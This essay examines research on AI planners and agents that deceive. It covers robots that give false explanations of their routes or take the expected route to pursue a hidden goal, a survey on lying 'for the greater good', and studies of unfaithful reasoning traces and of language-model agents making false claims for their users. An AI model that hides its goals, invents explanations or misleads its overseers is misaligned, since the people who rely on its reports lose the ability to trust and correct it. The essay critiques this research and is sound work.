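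In all these versions, a shorter explanation makes it easier for the agent to keep its optimal plan. A false explanation is sometimes shorter than any true one.

### Dropping the rule

The rule in step 2 keeps explanations honest by allowing only changes that bring the mental model closer to the agent's own. Chakraborti and colleagues remarked at the end of their paper on reconciliation that a planner without this rule could deceive people with explanations that are false according to its own model. The 2019 discussion of white lies in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* gives the example of a personal assistant that could lie to its user to make them eat healthily.

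In a 2019 workshop paper, *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati work out what the search would produce. In their example, Dave supervises a robot in a damaged building and asks it for a photo of the swimming pool. Dave has only the original blueprint, which doesn't show that rubble has since blocked several passages and some walls have collapsed. The robot sends him its plan, which takes the long way round through the pump and fan room because that is now the best route. Dave asks why it isn't taking one of the direct routes from the engine room.

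The robot can answer honestly by reporting rubble in two places. This explanation is minimally complete but not monotonic. Later that day, Dave notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot then has to report another blockage. A different pair of rubble reports would have been just as short and would have remained a complete explanation after Dave noticed the collapsed wall.

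The robot could also have given one of three false answers:

- **There is no door between the engine room and the pool.** This takes one change instead of two. The authors call it a lie of omission, because the robot denies part of its own model. To find it, the search uses an empty model as its target in place of the agent's, which allows it to delete anything the observer believes.
- **Rubble blocks the door.** This also takes one change. The authors call it a lie of commission, because the robot makes something up. The search now has no target and can add entries as well as delete them.
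- **There is a Wumpus in the area.** The Wumpus is a monster from a puzzle well known to AI students. It appears in neither model, so the robot would need some way of inventing new entries. The authors suggest borrowing from a program that generates storylines with the help of WordNet, a database of related words, and the group's later book suggests using a large language model.

Whether a lie counts as one of omission or commission depends on how the designer writes the model, as Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge. In the map study with 27 participants, the model listed clear paths, so the robot reported a blockage by deleting a "clear path" entry. In that notation, the invented rubble is also a deletion, which makes it a lie of omission. Because the labels describe changes to a list, two false statements that affect Dave in the same way can get different labels.

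In all three cases the robot's route is the best one, and only the reason it gives is false. The authors then drop the requirement that the route be the best, and call the result the persuasion process. It takes only the mental model and the plan, ignores the agent's own model, and produces any model in which the plan is optimal. A robot that had taken the long way by mistake, or to avoid some work, could justify the route with the same sentence about the missing door, and Dave would then be wrong about the route as well as the door.

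The robot can also mislead Dave without explaining anything. Suppose it really wants to relax by the pool. It sends Dave the direct route the blueprint suggests, then climbs over the rubble to the pool, hurting its feet a little. Dave sees the plan he expected and has no reason to question it. Unlike in the obfuscatory plans described earlier, where the real goal is hidden among several possible ones, the robot hides its goal behind the one Dave assumes it has.

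### Whether lies are harder to compute

Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that lying takes more computation than telling the truth. The honest search has at most $2^d$ combinations, where $d$ is the number of entries on which the models differ. For lies of commission, they put the limit at $2^{a+m}$, where $a$ and $m$ are the sizes of the agent's model and the mental model. Suppose each model answers the same ten yes-or-no questions and they disagree on three. The honest search then has at most $2^3 = 8$ combinations, while the limit for lies of commission is $2^{20}$, or more than a million.

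The second figure exaggerates the gap because it counts the two models separately, although they cover the same questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, including the eight that honest corrections can produce.

The number of candidates is also a poor guide to how long the search takes, because the search stops at the first success. In the pool example, the truth takes two changes and a lie takes one. In the ten-question example, an honest search would find a two-change explanation after checking at most three single changes and three pairs, while an unrestricted search would find a one-change lie after at most ten checks. Since the unrestricted search can also reach every true explanation, its shortest answer is never longer than the shortest true one.

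Checking a candidate explanation is hard whether it is true or a lie. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, studied the search for minimal true explanations and proved that a common version is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Solving such a problem means deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and computer scientists generally believe that this is harder than solving problems whose solutions are quick to check. Here, the choice is a set of changes that must make the plan at least as good as every foil, and a lie must meet the same requirement.

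The comparison therefore shows that an exhaustive search for lies has more possibilities to check, but it doesn't establish the authors' claim that truth is "always much easier". It also leaves out much of what makes lying difficult for people. The search tests only whether the plan is optimal in the changed model, not whether Dave will believe the robot or whether he will walk past the door the next day.

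### Lies, omissions and misleading actions

The group's book defines a lie as communicating information that the agent knows to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

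Denying that the door exists is a lie on both definitions. "Lie of omission" is a misleading name for it, because the robot makes a false statement rather than leaving something out. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so there are no lies of omission. The book adds to the confusion by using the phrase in one place for deleting entries from the mental model and in another for keeping an explanation short by relying on the observer's false beliefs.

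The two definitions can disagree when the agent is mistaken. Suppose the robot says that rubble blocks the door while believing the door is clear, but rubble has fallen there since it last looked. On the traditional definition the robot has lied, because it believed its statement was false. On the book's definition it hasn't, because the statement was true and so the robot couldn't have known it was false.

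| What the robot does | Is it a lie? | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Denies that the door exists, or invents a blockage | Yes | Yes, if Dave believes it |
| Reports two real blockages and leaves Dave wrong about others | No | Only if deliberately letting a false belief continue counts |
| Gives a true reason that played no part in its planning | Only if it claims to have used that reason | Yes, if it makes Dave misunderstand how it planned |
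| Takes the expected route for a hidden purpose | No | Yes, if it means Dave to be wrong about its goal |

The incomplete explanation is the least clear case. Some philosophers hold that a person can deceive by deliberately leaving someone else's false belief uncorrected. The robot knows that Dave still believes in passages that no longer exist, and its explanation is short partly because it doesn't correct those beliefs. This does no harm while Dave only wants to know whether the route is the best one, but it could do great harm if he later sends a rescuer down one of those passages.

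An explanation can also be false when its reason is constructed after the decision. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), a searcher on a similar map explains a detour by saying that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the building. This is true, but the searcher may not have reasoned at that level when choosing the route. If not, the explanation shows why the detour was necessary but gives a false account of how the searcher chose it.

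An action can mislead without any statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. The robot that heads for the pool does something similar. It says nothing to Dave except to acknowledge his order, which would be a lie only if the robot never meant to take the photo. A ban on lies in the book's sense would forbid the false statements about the door but allow the hidden goal and the uncorrected beliefs.

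### Whether someone has to program the lie

Chakraborti and Kambhampati maintain that deceptive behaviour of this kind "has to be explicitly programmed", except when an agent omits information to keep an explanation short.

For a planner that uses model reconciliation, this is mostly right, because someone has to remove the rule from step 2. But that person need not have a particular lie in mind, or even want the agent to deceive anyone. A search that can make any change and looks for the shortest explanation will return the missing door rather than the two rubble reports, because it requires one change instead of two. The explicable plan that takes the robot to the pool requires no change to the method, so it is a second exception, although the paper that describes it doesn't count it as one.

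The claim applies much less well to trained language models, because they learn from data how to explain themselves. Many of them write a reasoning trace, a passage that appears to show their working, before they answer. Kambhampati's group has studied whether these traces explain the answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports that models trained on incorrect traces sometimes answered more accurately than models trained on correct ones. Users found the traces that led to the highest accuracy the hardest to interpret.

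*Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that traces help a model's performance but carry no meaning that users can rely on. It finds only circumstantial evidence that traces correspond to the model's internal computation, so it advises against depending on them to monitor safety-critical systems. Readers may still trust them. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who could not check a model's answers were more likely to accept a wrong one when it came with a trace, or a summary of one, than when it came alone.

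The training experiments show that a model can give a correct answer with an incorrect trace. They don't show that any particular trace misrepresents how a model reached its answer, but they make it plausible that training can produce misleading explanations that nobody programmed. Such explanations may not be lies. A liar believes one thing and says another, and the experiments don't show a model doing that. A trace that doesn't match the answer is more like a reason constructed after the decision. And if a trace has no meaning for the user, as *Beyond Semantics* argues, it is doubtful that it counts as a statement.

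Honesty is also harder to check in a language model. A designer can check a planner's explanation, entry by entry, against the model that produced the plan. A trained network has no such list of entries, so a designer cannot simply add the rule from step 2.

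## When an AI agent may lie: the 2019 survey and the argument from medicine

A planner that can find false explanations still needs a policy on whether to use them. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) considered lies that an agent tells for the "greater good" while trying to help its team. They asked members of the public what they would accept between teammates, then compared the agent with a doctor who keeps the truth from a patient.

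### The rescue-team survey

The researchers recruited 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the blueprint of a building after an earthquake and imagined two teammates searching the floor for victims. In the first group, 49 people imagined dealing with a human teammate. In the second, 50 people judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate. In the third, 48 people imagined having a robot as their own teammate.

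All participants considered three cases. In the first, you don't know where your teammate will go next. If you falsely report that an area has been searched and is clear, your teammate will move to the right and you can concentrate on the upper half of the building.

The second case resembles the example of Dave and the swimming pool. Your teammate asks about your roundabout route, and it is quicker to say falsely that one door is blocked than to list all the rubble.

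In the third case, you need to get through a locked door but have no key, so you block your teammate's path. Your teammate has to take a longer route through that door, and you follow. The authors call this stigmergy, which means influencing others by changing the environment instead of sending messages.

For each case, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour was fine. They then rated it again, assuming that someone would replay the mission afterwards and the teammate would probably find out. A seventh question concerned a true explanation, constructed after the decision, that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map.

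| Behaviour | First answer | If the teammate will probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| False report that an area is clear | Divided between "agree" and "disagree" in all three groups | Almost unchanged |
| False explanation of a route | Mostly "agree"; about 60% positive when the teammate is a robot | Approval disappears, except when the teammate is a robot |
| Blocking the teammate's path | Ambivalent between humans, more support when a robot does it, about 60% positive when a human does it to a robot | Lower, with the groups in the same order |
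| True explanation not used in planning | Between humans, over half positive and 15% opposed; support about 10 points higher when a robot explains and highest when a human explains to a robot | Not asked |

With all the questions combined, participants split into two camps, one that approved and one that disapproved. The first two groups gave similar answers, and the third was about ten points more positive.

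### How much the answers show

Only the second group answered the question in the paper's title. The 60% figures come from the third group, so they measure how willing people are to mislead a robot, not to be misled by one. ASU News' story on the study, *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, nevertheless reported that the public was positive about AI lying for the greater good, and left out that approval generally fell when the teammate would find out.

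The similarity between the first two groups is hard to interpret. People in the first group judged something they might do, while people in the second judged a robot's conduct. If people are more lenient with themselves than with others, this leniency could hide a difference in how they regard humans and robots.

The groups were also small. With 48 people, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Two groups of this size would have to differ by about 20 points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. The paper reports no significance tests. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, the 2018 version of the study, Chakraborti and Kambhampati called the 60% support for blocking a robot's path "significantly positive", but they changed this to "relatively more positive" in the published version.

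Some of the summary statements are stronger than the answers justify. The authors write that the majority were "positive or neutral" towards most of the behaviours, but this would be true even if 40% approved, 20% were neutral and 40% disapproved, in which case an equally large majority would be negative or neutral. They also conclude that people "felt strongly" for or against, although most answers were "agree" or "disagree", normally the moderate options on a five-point scale.

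The wording of the questions probably raised approval. Participants had to say whether the lie was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance", or since it explained the route more effectively. The questions stated the benefit as fact and mentioned no possible harm. In a real rescue, a false "all clear" could leave a victim in an area that nobody searches, and a teammate who wrongly believes a door is blocked won't try to escape through it.

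The questions about the blocked path are also flawed because they ask whether it is fine "to provide this untrue information", although nobody in that case has said anything false. Some participants may have judged the case as described, while others judged a lie they imagined.

### Later surveys

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) ran a larger study and registered their analysis plan before collecting data. Their 424 participants in the United States read five stories about deception at work, by a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, and spokespeople for a drug company and a government. The deceiver was human for some participants and an AI system for others. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the AI's deception 0.02 points more permissible than the human's, with a standard error of 0.18, so the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.4 points.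 This supports the 2019 finding that people judge robots and humans alike, and the comparison is fairer because only the deceiver changed between versions.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about the earlier one. Sarkadi and colleagues recruited 810 people on Mechanical Turk, and only 424 passed the attention checks and finished. Chakraborti and Kambhampati used the same platform and mention no such checks.

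Neither survey shows that people judge all deception by machines alike. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study in which people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world when it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. Their objection to lies about capabilities matters for model reconciliation, because many of its explanations are statements about what the robot can do.

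According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, the nearly 500 participants in that study disapproved most of hidden deception, such as a cleaning robot that secretly films people. Like the robot that heads for the pool, the cleaning robot can deceive without saying anything false, so a ban on lies would not cover the kind of deception that people disliked most.

Even a perfect survey would show only what people accept, and that can change quickly. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) reports that as little as ten minutes of unpleasant negotiation could affect people's intention to use deceptive tactics in future, but such an experience does not make deception more permissible. Surveys can help a designer predict which lies will reduce people's trust in an agent. That loss of trust is one consequence to weigh, but surveys cannot show whether a lie wrongs the person who hears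 it.

### The greater-good argument

For that, Chakraborti and Kambhampati turn to an argument. They do not set it out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. The agent knows more than its human teammates, or reasons better.
2. A lie would produce a better result for the team than the truth.
3. The agent can foresee the consequences well enough to be confident of this.
4. A better result for the team is enough to justify a lie.

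The first premise is often true. A robot inside a damaged building may have seen rubble that its supervisor has not. This is a reason for the robot to share what it knows, or perhaps to choose the route itself, but it is not yet a reason to lie.

The second premise has to supply that reason, and the authors base it on limited communication, because rescuers have little time to talk and the lie is shorter. Their own cases make this doubtful. The seventh question gives a true explanation for the roundabout route in a single statement, like the lie about the door, and participants approved of it more. In the first case you could say, "You take the right side, I'll take the upper half," which is about as short as the false report. The main difference is that your teammate can refuse a request, whereas the false report takes away their reason to refuse.

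The authors identify the third premise as the critics' main concern. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent may have a faulty sensor or outdated information, or may overlook something. They add that people may be much more critical of an agent whose lie goes wrong than of one that makes an honest mistake. Even a small chance of discovery can then outweigh the benefit. If a lie saves one minute, but the teammate has a 5% chance of finding out and spending an extra 30 minutes checking the robot's later reports, the expected loss is 1.5 minutes, more than the lie saves.

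The fourth premise is a moral one, and philosophers disagree about it. Utilitarians can accept it, while Kant held that lying is always wrong.

### Whether the problem is misspecified values

An agent that counted only the minutes saved on the current task would tell that lie anyway. Chakraborti and Kambhampati distinguish this from the value alignment problem, in which a system behaves badly because its designers have misstated or misunderstood what people want. In their problem, a team can define its goal precisely and an agent may still find that lying serves that goal. They conclude that the remedy is a collective judgement about ethics, not a "reformulation of algorithms".

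Chakraborti and Kambhampati are right about some cases, such as a team whose members care only about finding victims and don't mind being misled. That team's agent has the correct goal, and whether it should lie is a purely moral question. But most people care whether their teammates tell them the truth, and a goal that leaves this out is misspecified, however precisely it is written. Chakraborti and Kambhampati come close to accepting this in their workshop sequel, where they say that deception over repeated interactions is hard to justify without a measure of utility that includes trust.

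People have to decide whether they want model reconciliation's rule against false corrections, but the algorithm also matters because a programmer can use it to enforce their decision.

### The comparison with doctors

The argument draws on medicine because the relationship between doctor and patient is perhaps the only one in which people have widely considered white lies acceptable, or even necessary. The *Decorum*, an ancient text in the Hippocratic tradition, advises doctors to work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient", because many patients have taken a turn for the worse after hearing what lay ahead. In the nineteenth century, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth a doctor knows than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag.

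Doctors also lie to hide their mistakes, but the authors leave those lies aside. They compare the robot to a doctor who withholds bad news, since both know more than the other person and believe the truth would do harm. They admit this attitude is "patronizing". Most of what they then report about medicine counts against letting robots do the same.

First, support for such deception has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. The best argument for it is the placebo, a treatment that the doctor knows has no clinical effect of its own but that can relieve symptoms. But the ethical guidance that the authors cite limits placebos to rare cases in which the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient has a strong need for some prescription. The robot's lie about the door would fail a similar test, because the robot could give the true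 explanation without causing harm.

Placebos also work only while patients trust their doctors, so they lose their effect once people know that doctors deceive. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm. Each lie may look harmless, but together the lies destroy the trust they depend on. The authors think this weakens the greater-good argument for letting machines lie, since most people will deal with machines over long periods. The damage may be worse for machines than for doctors, because a rule in a robot's software applies to every copy, so one discovered lie can discredit all of them.

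Concealment also complicates consent, because if a doctor hides part of the truth, it is unclear what the patient has agreed to. In *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), the court found malpractice after a surgeon re-broke a patient's leg without consent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), the court held a surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that they would have refused the operation.

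Neither judgment depended on a false statement. In *Chester* the surgeon was at fault for not warning the patient of a risk. By that standard, even an honest robot could be at fault for what its minimal explanation leaves out.

The last objection concerns the purpose of the relationship. Some writers on medical ethics describe treatment as a kind of play that the doctor directs and the patient knowingly joins. Both expect it to end with the patient healthy and independent again, and a lie may be defensible if the truth would prevent that. A search robot and its supervisor have no such shared aim, and the robot's lie about the door does not make Dave more able to decide for himself.

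### Consent and invited trust

The 2019 paper calls the comparison with medicine a starting point for discussion and does not say when an AI agent may lie. Chakraborti and Kambhampati are more definite in the workshop sequel, where they say that designers should either avoid such behaviour or establish in advance that people agree to an agent that may deceive them for the greater good. Designers who choose the second course must also show real gains over long-term use.

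Sreedharan and colleagues are more reserved in their book. They suggest that white lies could help when a true explanation takes a person too long to process, but they set the ethical questions aside and ask how anyone could guarantee that a lie will benefit the team. They call for better ways to model trust, and write in the preface that it is "not clear whether we want AI agents to engage in" white lies.

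Agreement in advance may be hard to get. Survey participants said how they would feel if the teammate found out afterwards, but they were not asked whether they would consent beforehand. Consent could also make the lie less believable, because if Dave has agreed that the robot may give him false explanations, he can no longer be sure that a door is blocked when the robot says so.

A theory from business ethics helps to explain why consent matters. Kim and colleagues, in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, argue that a lie is wrong when the speaker has invited the listener's trust and then breaks it. In one of their examples, a car dealer says that the car doesn't sell for less than $25,000 anywhere in the area, and the buyer claims to have only $20,000. Both are lying, but neither expects the other to take these claims literally, so neither does anything wrong. If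 the dealer falsely says that mechanics have recently certified the airbags, the buyer has every reason to rely on the claim, so the lie is wrong.

What counts as an invitation to trust depends on convention. Kim and colleagues believe that price negotiations in Scandinavia invite more trust than those in the United States, so the same lie could be permissible in one place but not the other. They also warn that people may trust a chatbot about prices when they would not trust a human dealer. Researchers could test this by asking people how surprised they would be to learn that the seller had lied.

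By this standard, the false reports in the rescue survey are like the lie about the airbags. Teammates in a damaged building rely on each other's reports for their safety, so the lies are wrong even if the team gains from them. If the teammates consented to being lied to, the reports would no longer be an invitation to trust, but the team would lose a source of information that it needs. The standard does not settle the case of the blocked path, because it applies only to statements.

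### The case for robots that can deceive

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell take a more permissive view in their 2017 chapter *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, arguing that robots need to be able to deceive to take a full part in human society. In an interview with Gizmodo, Isaac defined deception neutrally, as an act intended to misdirect someone or give them a false belief. Examples include praising a colleague's haircut and, in Bridewell's case, tripling the estimated time for a job to leave room for problems.

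On their account, a robot must be able to represent other people's beliefs and goals. It also needs standing norms, such as "be truthful", and ulterior motives, which are goals that can override those norms. The same abilities would help it detect lies. In a passage from the chapter quoted by Tech4Future, they warn that robots without this skill "would be vulnerable to manipulation by malicious humans".

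Isaac's best example is a murderer who demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie could only stay silent instead of sending him the wrong way. This is a good argument against an absolute ban on lying, but it does not help much with the rescue team, because a teammate has a claim to the truth and the murderer does not. The haircut case differs from both because little depends on whether the compliment is sincere. Isaac and Bridewell show that a robot may sometimes need the ability to deceive, but not that it should deceive a cooperative partner to save time.

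### Rules that agents do not follow

All these positions assume that someone can decide when an agent lies. In 2019 Kambhampati told ASU News that because people build AI systems, "we can control when they can and cannot fabricate". Current language-model agents are harder to control than he suggested. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that act on a user's behalf and found that telling them never to lie for the user did not lower their rate of false claims. In most messages with false claims, the agent mentioned something true, such as the user's real earlier work, and drew a conclusion from it that contradicted other evidence the agent had. One agent reasoned that a claim about its user would contradict the evidence, and later decided that the claim was "not a lie".

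In another of these experiments, agents had a ready-made excuse available. A user called Alice preferred to avoid Bob, and her agent accepted a slot offered by George and then said that she was booked. When Alice had no such preference, the agent asked George to move instead. The excuse was true, but the reason for it was Alice's wish to avoid Bob. The most popular explanation in the rescue survey was also a true statement that had played no part in the decision, but it helped the teammate understand why the route made sense. Alice's excuse keeps the others from understanding why she isn't available, so the respondents' approval of the rescue explanation does not extend to excuses like hers.
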